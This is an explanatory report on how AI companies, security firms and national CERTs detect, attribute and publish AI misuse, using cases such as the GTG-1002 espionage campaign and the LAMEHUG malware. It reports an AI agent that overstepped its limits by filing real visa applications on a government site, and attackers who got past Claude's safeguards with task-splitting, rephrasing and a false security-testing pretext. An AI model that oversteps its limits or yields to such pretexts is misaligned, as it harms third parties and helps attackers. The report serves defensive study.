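# Reporting the Misuse of AI: Companies, Security Firms and Governments

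## What AI misuse reporting is and who does it

AI misuse is the use of an AI system to cause harm or break the law. Fraudsters use chatbots to write convincing letters, spies use them to prepare break-ins, propagandists use them to write articles under false names, and abusers use image generators to make sexual pictures of people without their consent. AI misuse reporting means sharing information about such acts with victims, companies, the authorities or the public.

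Five kinds of organisation do most AI misuse reporting. AI companies develop models or serve them to users, and they watch for customers who break their rules. Security companies defend their customers' computer systems and study attacks on them. National computer emergency response teams (CERTs) receive reports of cyberattacks in their countries and issue warnings. Police forces take complaints from victims. The editors of incident databases compile public collections of AI incidents, mostly from the news. An incident is, broadly, an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, though definitions vary across laws and databases.

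### Misuse and the events that resemble it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) distinguishes misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, from malfunction, in which a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. A chatbot malfunctions when it invents the dose of a medicine, but it is doing what its user asked when it writes a forged invoice for a swindler. A misuse report therefore has to describe a person or group and their aims, while a malfunction report can often describe the system alone.

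In a control incident, an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, oversteps its limits although neither its operator nor an attacker told it to. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) describes an incident that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a United States government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Nobody meant any harm, so there is no culprit to trace and no criminal infrastructure to block. Reporting of such incidents is also at an early stage. Companies decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script*. According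 to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, the public learned of the recent cases only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, government evaluators and the firms that the agents had breached.

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a program that an attacker could exploit. It exists whether or not anyone exploits it, and often nobody does. Researchers usually report it to the program's maker, and many vulnerabilities receive a number in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. AI products have vulnerabilities too. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists several flaws in AI agents that already have CVE numbers.

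In AI misuse, a criminal uses AI as a tool, and the victim may never have used AI. This differs from an attack on an AI system, where the AI is the target. For instance, an attacker might steer a company's AI agent without logging in to it, by hiding instructions in a document that the agent will later read.

One crime can involve both an ordinary break-in and misuse of AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who broke into companies and stole, among other things, the digital keys the companies used to pay for AI services. They then used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the attacks appeared in the AI company's records under a victim's account.

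### One phishing case and its witnesses

An invented case shows how evidence of a single crime ends up in different places. A criminal opens a chatbot account under a false name and asks for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, in three languages. Later that week, the criminal gets help with parts of a program that copies saved passwords, then sends the reminder to 400 small firms with the program attached. This is called phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files. A hotel, a dental practice and a driving school open the attachment. The program sends their passwords to a server that the criminal rents, and ten days later the hotel's bank account is empty.

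Staff at the AI company can see the account, its payment details, its network address, and the prompts and answers. Companies act on much of this evidence. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that automated safeguards and human investigators had identified as breaking its cyber-related rules. But a request for an invoice reminder looks like ordinary office work, and the company cannot see whether the emails are sent or who opens them.

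In real cases too, AI companies often see only part of an operation. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), malicious activity seldom stays on one platform, and some operators use several AI models at different stages. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* exposed a Russian propaganda operation in Latin America. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to make the propaganda itself. An AI company that can read the list of targets still may not know which attacks succeeded. In the spying campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers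 targeted roughly 30 organisations, and the company's investigators could confirm a handful of break-ins.

Investigators can partly make up for this by looking beyond their own platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a sham research institute with a website of copied academic work. It covers the AI activity and the other findings in separate sections.

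The security company that protects the hotel works from the victim's side. Its analysts have the email, the program, the address of the server and a log of what left the hotel's network. They can compare the program with files from other customers, but they usually cannot tell that a chatbot helped to write the email or the program. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, people who had conversed for five minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, took its text for human writing 77% of the time. However, researchers have found experimental malicious programs that contact an AI service while they run, which leaves a trace of the AI on the victim's side.

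The national CERT receives complaints from the dental practice and the driving school, neither of which has a security company. Because both complaints mention the same server, the CERT's staff can see that this is one campaign and warn everyone else. But their view depends on who complains, and Bengio and colleagues report that victims of AI-enabled fraud often keep quiet out of embarrassment or fear of further harm.

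The editors of an incident database may see one article in a local newspaper about the hotel's loss. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a survey of reporting channels, says that the AI Incident Database, the best known of these collections, gathers reports from the news media. If the journalist did not know about the chatbot, the article gives the editors no reason to think the case is an AI incident.

| Reporter | Evidence | Blind spots | Audience | Motive |
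|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Accounts, payments, prompts and answers | Events on victims' networks; work done with other companies' models | The public, other AI companies, authorities | Enforcing its rules, warning others, reputation |
| Security company | Emails, malicious files, servers, victims' networks | The attacker's prompts; organisations that are not customers | Customers, other defenders, the press | Protecting customers, winning new ones |
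| National CERT | Complaints from several victims, tips from partners | Victims who stay silent; whether AI played a part | Organisations in its country, other CERTs | Public duty to limit damage |
| Police | Victims' statements, seized devices, records obtained by court order | Crimes without a complainant; suspects abroad | Prosecutors and courts | Identifying and convicting offenders |
| Incident database | News stories and submissions from the public | Whatever the press missed or misunderstood | Researchers, policymakers, the public | Learning from past harm |

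Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, reach the same conclusion about AI incidents in general: no single actor can see all the signs of harm, so detection needs several actors. Automatic monitoring still leaves a need for people who notice and complain. They cite an analysis of faults in AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those were mostly technical failures that nobody was trying to hide. Criminals do try to hide misuse, so monitors may well miss a larger share of it.

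AI companies began reporting misuse publicly on 14 February 2024, when Microsoft published *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) and OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). The reports combined two of these views. Microsoft's analysts had observed activity on the infrastructure of hacking groups they already followed and shared their findings with OpenAI, which closed accounts belonging to five state-linked groups: two Chinese, one Iranian, one North Korean and one Russian. Neither company had yet seen a particularly novel AI-enabled attack. OpenAI promised to keep informing the public and in May published *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024).

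Such publications are called threat reports, the security industry's term for accounts of malicious activity that a company has studied. Companies publish them for mixed reasons, which affect what the reports contain. Anthropic says it publishes because it has a responsibility to disclose, and it hopes other developers will recognise similar patterns on their own platforms. Microsoft wanted to expose early, small steps by well-known groups, and it used the same post to promote its security product, Copilot for Security. Companies also choose which cases to include. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones, so they can serve as warnings but are nearly useless for estimating how common misuse is.

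### Indicators, attribution and near misses

An indicator of compromise is a technical trace that others can use to recognise an attack, such as a server's address or a file's fingerprint (a short code computed from its contents). In the invented case, the address of the criminal's server is an indicator, and any firm can search its logs for it to find out in minutes whether its passwords went there. A real example from Anthropic's 2026 report is a domain name that imitated the French national police, which a criminal used for a shop selling stolen payment-card records.

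Indicators become outdated, and AI speeds this up. The same report describes a Russian spying operation whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malicious programs, and rewrote those that had been detected until the products no longer recognised them. A fingerprint of the old version doesn't match the rewritten one, though it still helps past victims discover that they were attacked.

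Attribution is a judgement about who was behind an operation. Microsoft attributed some of the ChatGPT use in 2024 to a group it calls Forest Blizzard and links to Unit 26165 of Russian military intelligence. Other researchers track an overlapping group as APT28 or Fancy Bear, so a reader who doesn't know the aliases could mistake one group for three. Attributions also vary in strength. Anthropic labelled the actor in its Russian spying case GTG-20006 and called its attribution "consistent with" public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, another Russian group, which is a much weaker claim than naming a group and its unit. The evidence included a Russian-speaking operator, the choice of targets and the methods. Anthropic's investigators add that technical skill is no longer a reliable clue, because AI now lets individuals run campaigns that once took a skilled team.

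A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The criminal's message to a timber merchant would have been a near miss if the mail filter had stopped it. For AI companies, the most common near miss is probably a model's refusal to help. Microsoft saw Salmon Typhoon, one of the two Chinese groups, ask a model for help with code that might have served a malicious purpose, and the model refused. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts both near misses and harmful events as incidents, whereas the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "incident" only for actual harm and calls a potential danger a hazard.

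The argument for collecting near misses is that they reveal an attacker's intentions before anyone is harmed. Mature high-risk industries collect them routinely, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Refused requests are hard to interpret, though, because a company's models may refuse many suspicious requests from students, novelists and security professionals. A criminal refused by one model can also try another, so what one company records as a near miss may be the start of an attack that succeeded elsewhere.

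### Four tests of reporting

Speed, duplication, credit for discovery and usable data are the four tests by which to compare one way of reporting misuse with another.

Speed is how soon after discovery the information reaches someone who can act on it. If the criminal keeps the server for three weeks, a warning can save some of the 400 firms only if it arrives within that time. Public threat reports are often slow. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so some readers learned of a case about nine months after it ended. The company also shares intelligence privately with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which may be much faster.

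Duplication arises when several organisations describe the same operation without making the connection clear. The AI company, the hotel's security company and the CERT could each publish an account of the invoice emails under a different name, and a careless reader would count three campaigns. A second report can still be useful if readers can tell that it belongs with the first. Wei and Heim point to American records of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, where air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that others had already submitted.

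Credit for discovery concerns who first noticed the misuse and how. In the February 2024 case, the investigation began when Microsoft observed the attackers' infrastructure, and OpenAI closed the accounts. If OpenAI had published alone and left out Microsoft's tip, readers would have overestimated OpenAI's own monitoring. Misplaced credit also discourages sharing, because a security company or victim that hands over evidence and sees someone else announce the discovery has less reason to share again.

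Data are usable if the recipient can act on them. In its 2024 post, Microsoft sorted the attackers' behaviour into nine categories, such as AI-assisted research on vulnerabilities, which helps analysts compare cases. The post gave no server addresses or file fingerprints, so a hotel's technician would have had nothing to search for. Another AI company, by contrast, may have little use for the address of the criminal's server and would rather know how the requests developed from day to day, so that its staff can look for the same pattern.

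## How AI companies find misuse and what they publish

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes six steps in the company's work against misuse: staff detect suspicious activity, investigate it, attribute it to someone where the evidence allows, disrupt it by banning accounts, strengthen safeguards, and share what they have learned. Reports by OpenAI and Google show most of the same steps.

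### Detecting and investigating

Anthropic learns of suspicious activity from automated tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information. The tools include classifiers, programs that separate suspicious requests from acceptable ones. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. The work was to take place at a military research institute, so Anthropic's investigators looked further. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude, the company's model, from countries where Anthropic offers no service.

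Other cases begin with a tip. OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform, which led Anthropic to an account used to write political posts for Kenyan audiences in batches of 50. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, led to a propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), a lead from WhatsApp exposed a fraud network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT.

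Misuse is easy to miss when each request looks innocent. A Chinese app studio ran more than 4,700 AI characters on dating apps that it advertised as fully human, and the characters talked with at least 25,000 people in two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. Claude refused nine out of ten of an Iranian spyware developer's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less well once the developer split the job into small tasks over several sessions. Investigators can also lack records. In the chikungunya case, they had less to read because the platform used a service with zero data retention, which means the provider does not store prompts and answers.

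When there are records, investigators read the prompts, answers and files, and compare account details. Users often describe their own schemes. A propagandist in Bangladesh sent requests to Claude from a program called "fake_news_3.py" and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Members of the Cambodian network used ChatGPT to manage staff and record workers' debts and fines. Some conversations mentioned escape attempts, so OpenAI's investigators suspected that some of the people running the scams were victims of forced labour.

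But criminals exaggerate, and the AI company often has no independent figures. A Malaysian propaganda platform's dashboard recorded millions of views, and the Cambodian fraudsters mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could verify these numbers. Anthropic also can't see where propaganda goes once it leaves Claude, so its investigators search the internet for matching text. They found a post by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that matched Claude's output exactly.

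Google can also find misuse through the victims of attacks, because it owns Mandiant, a firm that organisations call in after a break-in. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, draws on Mandiant's cases, on activity in Google's AI model Gemini, and on research by the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG). In one case, the group found an attack program that exploited a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. The analysts concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw, though they did not think it was Gemini. The program contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, as AI-written code often does. Such clues make AI involvement likely, but they do not identify the model or the account, so an AI company cannot ban anyone based on them alone.

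### Attributing, disrupting and sharing

Attribution is easiest when users name their employer. The people behind three Iranian propaganda operations hid their location with foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks (VPNs), but told Claude where they worked and produced documents with their institutions' branding. In other cases the evidence is thinner, and Anthropic's confidence varies. It linked one influence operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence, but judged with low confidence that an attempt to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria came from a contractor for Chinese state security rather than from the agency itself.

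Evidence from outside the AI company strengthens an attribution. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group that registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. Two security companies had already described overlapping activity, so OpenAI's conclusion did not depend only on its own records.

People or organisations named in a report may dispute it. In August 2026, OpenAI linked the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel, to a Russian influence operation. The Jerusalem Post reported that the institute "strongly rejects" an article in the French newspaper *Le Monde* that relied on OpenAI's findings. Outsiders could check part of the story. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that the institute listed as affiliates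 at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. OpenAI also found that 34 of the 36 institute articles it reviewed came from elsewhere on the internet, as Constantinescu (2026) notes in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation*, and anyone can repeat that search. These checks show that the website was deceptive, but readers must rely on OpenAI to identify who controlled the ChatGPT accounts, because only OpenAI can see the account data.

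Disruption usually means banning accounts. In its section on weapons, Anthropic defines a disrupted operation as one in which it banned every account it could link to the actor, and says this shut down the whole operation. But actors may keep what they have already built. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets had a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a phone surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, and the system still runs on local computers with a different model. Banned users can also regain access, as the operator of the platform for virus researchers did within days.

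Investigators then pass their findings to the staff who build safeguards. Anthropic's September 2026 report repeatedly mentions new detection methods but doesn't say how many later attempts they caught. It is more specific about failures. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but after the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for police "control". In a related case, it complied over many sessions. These admissions reflect badly on Anthropic, which makes the rest of the report more believable.

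Companies say little about who receives their findings. OpenAI mentions "industry partners and relevant authorities", and Anthropic uses similar words. Anthropic is more specific about the dating apps, saying that it gave details of the app store listings to Apple and Google. In its biology cases, it withheld the names of institutions, countries and biological agents because the users were working scientists who may have meant no harm. Some of this secrecy is justified, but it prevents readers from knowing whether a warning reached anyone who could use it.

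### The published reports

Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. The latest covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A count of its sections gives 44 cases: ten of surveillance, nine influence operations, seven of distillation, six of hacking, six of conventional weapons development, five in biology and one of fraud. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, and Anthropic objects to companies that do so secretly and on an industrial scale. Apart from one distillation case, none involved Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models, so the report offers little evidence of how criminals would use the strongest systems.

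OpenAI has moved from collections of cases towards smaller reports. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, lists eight entries in its contents. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, covers two groups of accounts from China. The report on the Cambodian network followed on 31 July, the one on the Burke Institute on 25 August, and one on a Russian and an Iranian influence operation on 8 October. OpenAI also disclosed a distillation campaign with more than 15,000 accounts, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026).

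Google publishes a report roughly every quarter. In 2026 it published editions in February and May, then *From Prompting to Autonomy* on 8 September and *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* on 16 November, both in the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* series. Microsoft's February 2024 post is still a useful comparison because it began with a security team's work.

Other developers are harder to compare. Meta's adversarial threat reports describe networks of fake accounts that the company removed from Facebook and Instagram, so they start from behaviour on a social network rather than use of an AI model. It is less clear what xAI, Mistral and the main Chinese developers publish. Anthropic named only OpenAI and Google as other developers that had drawn attention to distillation, and its report presents the Chinese developers as the culprits.

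Anthropic and OpenAI both describe the effect of propaganda using the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for material confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. Anthropic placed the Kenyan posts in Category One and the Central African radio operation in Category Four. OpenAI rated the Russian operation in its October report Category Five, the highest level it has given to an operation it disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that some of the false claims spread widely enough to provoke fact-checks and official denials. The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though that number does not measure how many people read the articles.

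A low rating may mean that the propaganda was unconvincing, or that the company banned the accounts before it could spread.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | September 2026 | 10 June, 31 July, 25 August and 8 October 2026 | 11 May 2026 | 14 February 2024 |
| Period covered | December 2025 to August 2026 | No common period | Since the February 2026 edition | No fixed period |
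| Number of cases | 44 | 6 in four reports | Arranged by theme, without a total | 5 state-linked groups |
| Kinds of harm | Hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, weapons, distillation | Influence operations, fraud | Hacking, malicious programs, influence operations | Hacking |
| Indicators | For many cases, but not in biology | No list in the June and July reports | Names of malicious programs, code excerpts, sample prompts | No server addresses or file fingerprints |
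| Evidence of real effect | Ranges from large data thefts to propaganda without an audience | Ranges from Category One to Category Five | One planned mass attack, possibly prevented | No particularly novel attack |
| Recipients | Apple and Google in the fraud case, mostly unnamed otherwise | Mostly unnamed | An unnamed software maker | OpenAI |

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Threat reports describe individual cases, but Anthropic has also published a study of many accounts. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its cyber rules. They chose accounts with enough detail for analysis, summarised the activity of each, and matched the actions in the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' aims (tactics) and the ways they achieve them (techniques).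 The accounts yielded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds three components: how threatening the actor is, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the observed or potential impact. Many traditional formulas multiply such factors, so a single zero makes the whole risk zero. For example, if someone has used Claude to write a working malicious program but has not attacked anybody yet, and the impact counts as zero, multiplication gives a score of zero, while addition preserves the other two components. A high score means that a case deserves attention, but it does not predict that an attack will succeed.

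Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 67.3% used it to develop malicious programs and 64.7% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, getting from one computer to others inside a network. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique was as clear an indicator of a risky account. The number of techniques an account used was a much weaker indicator of risk. Its correlation with the score was 0.27, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The actor's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score.

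The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous work, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also say that the number of actors is growing, but their evidence is this rising share, which could rise even if the total fell. The percentages could have moved in the same way if Anthropic had become better at finding serious attackers and had stopped documenting minor ones.

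The selection of accounts also limits what the other numbers can show. An account that made two suspicious requests before its ban probably left too little detail for analysis, so the sample may lean towards busy users. The study gives neither the total number of bans nor an estimate of how many attackers escaped detection. It also treats each account as a separate actor, although one person can hold several. The Bangladeshi propagandist rotated through 29. If attackers in the sample also used several accounts, the study counts some of them more than once. The risk score depends partly on Anthropic's own classifiers, and readers see anonymised results rather than the accounts.

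Another limit is that MITRE ATT&CK has no category for an AI agent that runs several stages of an attack and decides on the next one, which is what distinguished the most dangerous actor in the study.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

That actor was GTG-1002. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for people who abuse AI. The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it in November, attributing it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

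The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming and running commands, and connected it to freely available security-testing software. According to the November report, they divided the work into harmless-looking tasks and falsely told Claude that it was helping a legitimate security company test its clients' defences. Claude then scouted networks, broke into them, moved between computers, and selected and extracted data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people made a few important decisions in each attack. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

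Of the roughly 30 targets, a handful were confirmed victims, including government bodies and critical infrastructure in several countries. In the later study, GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to how the attackers linked the techniques, which let Claude carry out long sequences without a person choosing each command. Counting techniques alone would have placed the group among dozens of medium-risk actors.

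Security researchers complained that outsiders could not check the November report because it contained no indicators of compromise. Some also doubted that AI had done as much of the work as Anthropic claimed. Anthropic's estimate depends on records of prompts and commands that only Anthropic holds, and on a judgement about what counts as one piece of work. Anthropic notified affected organisations and may have had reasons to keep the indicators private, such as protecting victims, but those private warnings do not help outside researchers test its public claims.

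Later publications only partly addressed the complaint. The June 2026 study added the number of techniques and a description of the software, but no server addresses or file fingerprints. The September 2026 report has no section on GTG-1002, but it includes indicators for many of its new cases, such as the addresses attackers connected from and the websites they controlled, which makes those cases easier for outsiders to check.

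### Why the reports cannot show how common misuse is

Anthropic chose novel cases over typical ones for its September report, so it was unlikely to include routine fraud, such as a scammer asking for a polite letter. Fraud accounts for one of Anthropic's 44 cases, while three of the eight entries in OpenAI's February 2026 report concern scams. This difference is not evidence that fraudsters prefer ChatGPT, since the two companies may simply have chosen different kinds of cases to publish.

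The published cases also include only people the companies caught. In its discussion of biology, Anthropic says that users who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated, because a more capable user can present the same work as medical research. The published cases may therefore overrepresent careless users.

Estimating how common misuse is requires the number of accounts used for it, the number of accounts examined, and an estimate of how many cases the company missed. If a company bans 1,000 accounts in spring and 2,000 in autumn, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have twice as many customers, a better classifier, or one repeat offender who opened 1,000 new accounts. The reports do not give the totals needed to distinguish these explanations.

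In its September report, Anthropic describes examining 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states. It found about 35 research efforts in biology, most of them ordinary civilian science. This is more informative than a list of alarming cases because it includes harmless work. However, Anthropic does not say how many accounts it examined or how many of the efforts were worrying.

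The companies' numbers can't be meaningfully added together because each company counts different things. OpenAI counted more than 15,000 accounts in its distillation case, whereas Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. An exchange is a request and its answer, so a single account can produce thousands of them.

Much misuse leaves no trace at any AI company. Meta, Mistral and several Chinese developers have released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on a private computer. The developer then sees no prompts and has no account to close. OpenAI found that a Chinese programme of online harassment and propaganda, which its operators called "cyber special operations", emphasised such models. Some users combine Claude with other models. A Chinese defence researcher who used Claude to build software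 for planning attacks on air defences also ran a separate model on an internal network. The platform for virus researchers sent requests that Claude would refuse to another company's more permissive model. A fall in misuse of Claude could therefore mean that people had given up or that they had switched to other models.

The publisher also has an interest in the story. OpenAI devoted its June 2026 report to two groups of Chinese accounts, one criticising American data centres and the other American tariffs and technology policy. It connected the second group to a network that falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI depends on data centres, and the network was attacking its reputation. OpenAI rated the activity Category One and found little engagement, but still presented it as significant for American AI. An organisation without that interest might have covered the same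 evidence in one paragraph.

A company's commercial interests can also influence what it publishes. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), a short companion to its November report, promotes the company's own AI security service. Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, which supports its own policy of restricted access. The companies it accuses of distillation are its commercial rivals, and it claims that two of them secretly used Claude to answer their customers' questions.

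A company's interest in a finding does not make it false, and agreement between companies with different evidence gives it some support. According to Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, Google's September report reached a conclusion similar to Anthropic's from the same month, that AI gives small groups abilities that once required a state. Google can draw on Mandiant's work for victims as well as on activity in its own model. The accusations of distillation also have support from outside the industry. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that three American security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of "systematic" distillation in the week of Anthropic's report. That makes the general accusation more credible, but it does not confirm the figure of 151 million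 exchanges, which comes from Anthropic's own records.

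## What national CERTs and security companies report

A criminal who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no records at an AI company, but the attack may leave traces on the victim's network. National CERTs and security companies work from those traces, and a few kinds can show that the attacker used AI.

### Evidence of AI use on the victim's side

The clearest evidence comes from malicious programs that contact a language model while they run. Such a program needs a prompt and usually a key, a code that identifies a customer of an AI service. Analysts who have a copy of the program can often extract both. *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes a search for these prompts and keys in large collections of files.

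A prompt inside a program is strong evidence because it shows that the program's author meant to use a model, and usually for what purpose. The researchers searched for text structured like a prompt, then had a language model score each prompt for malicious intent. They found many hacking tools built around AI. But a malicious prompt doesn't prove that anyone committed a crime. The security company ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, a program that used a model to write ransomware code (ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays), but the program turned out to be a university research project.

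Finding a key to an AI service in a file is weak evidence that the file is malicious. SentinelLABS searched a year's worth of files on VirusTotal, a website where people check suspicious files, and found more than 7,000 that contained such keys. Almost all of them were harmless, and some developers had probably forgotten to remove their keys. The search also led to MalTerminal, a program that has its operator choose between ransomware and a tool for remote control, but the researchers found no sign that anyone had used it in an attack.

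Keys become more useful once analysts know that a program is malicious. The AI provider can look up the account behind the key, check any records it has and cancel the key, which may stop the program from working. In November 2025, Google described PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that used Gemini to rewrite its own code to avoid recognition by antivirus products. Because the program relied on Google's own model, Google could both analyse the file and disable the resources behind it, whereas most security companies would have to ask someone else to disable them.

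Investigators need a copy of a malicious program, or the content of its requests, to confirm that it used an AI model. Records of network traffic are less reliable. A connection from an office computer to an AI service usually means that an employee has asked a chatbot something, and the internet security company Akamai found a malicious program that disguised its communications as requests to a model. Some attackers also use AI tools already installed on the victim's computer, so the requests may appear in the victim's own account. QUIETVAULT, which Google observed in real operations, uses such tools to search the computer for passwords and keys.

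An attacker's own server can reveal much more, because it may hold plans and notes from before the break-in. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a server that a criminal had left open to anyone on the internet. It held AI-written attack plans, victims' data and the code for the criminal's tools. Such files are strong evidence of how attackers used AI, but investigators find them only when attackers are careless, so they reveal less about skilled criminals.

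The style of the code is the weakest evidence. AWS lists several signs of AI help in the criminal's tools, such as comments that only repeat a function's name, empty documentation, and more attention to the output's layout than to the program's reliability. Several such signs together make AI help likely, especially when other files support the conclusion. But many honest programmers now publish code with the same features, and a criminal can copy it without using a chatbot. Investigators also can't tell from style how much a person changed the code afterwards.

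It is even harder to tell whether AI was used in phishing emails, because investigators often have only the text. In its 2025 report on data breaches, the telecoms company Verizon cited a partner's data showing that machine-written text in malicious emails had doubled in two years, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. The accuracy of that figure depends on the partner's method of recognising machine-written text.

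### CERT-UA's advisory on LAMEHUG

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's national CERT, CERT-UA, learned of emails to government bodies that appeared to come from a ministry representative. The attachment looked like a compressed PDF but contained a malicious program, which CERT-UA named LAMEHUG and other organisations call by other names. A week later, CERT-UA published an advisory, *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025).

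LAMEHUG used a language model to write its commands. The program contained fixed task descriptions in ordinary language, such as collecting information about the computer. It sent them to Qwen 2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, through Hugging Face, which hosts and runs AI models for customers. The model returned commands, and LAMEHUG executed them. Google, which studied the same program, notes that it did so blindly. LAMEHUG gathered details about the computer's hardware, processes and network connections, copied office documents and PDFs from the user's folders, and sent everything to the attackers.

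This design helps the attacker because security products often recognise a malicious program by its commands, and a model can word them differently each time. However, the program stops working if the AI service cancels its key. The attackers seem to have prepared for that. SentinelLABS found 284 different Hugging Face keys across several copies of the program, all from a collection of leaked credentials that had been circulating since 2023. The requests therefore probably came from the accounts of people who had nothing to do with the attack, and banning those accounts would have revealed little about the attackers.

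The attackers used the open-weight model through Hugging Face's service instead of running it themselves, so Hugging Face may have had records of their requests. Alibaba, which developed the model, probably saw none of them. A warning to Alibaba would have gone to the wrong company.

The advisory is strong evidence that the attackers used AI, but much weaker evidence that AI made them more dangerous. The attackers set the tasks in advance, and a competent programmer could have written the same commands into the program. The model did not choose the targets or decide what to do next, unlike Claude in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed four months later.

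CERT-UA's advisory describes the emails, the program, the model, the hosting service and the types of stolen files. It also covers two other variants, one of which posed as an uncensored AI image generator. The attackers sent the emails from a hijacked account and controlled the program through legitimate websites or servers that they had broken into, so defenders could not rely on blocking everything with a bad reputation. The original advisory also includes indicators of compromise. SOC Prime's *Detect UAC-0001 Attacks with LAMEHUG Malware* shows how security teams could use the company's product to turn these indicators into searches of their own systems.

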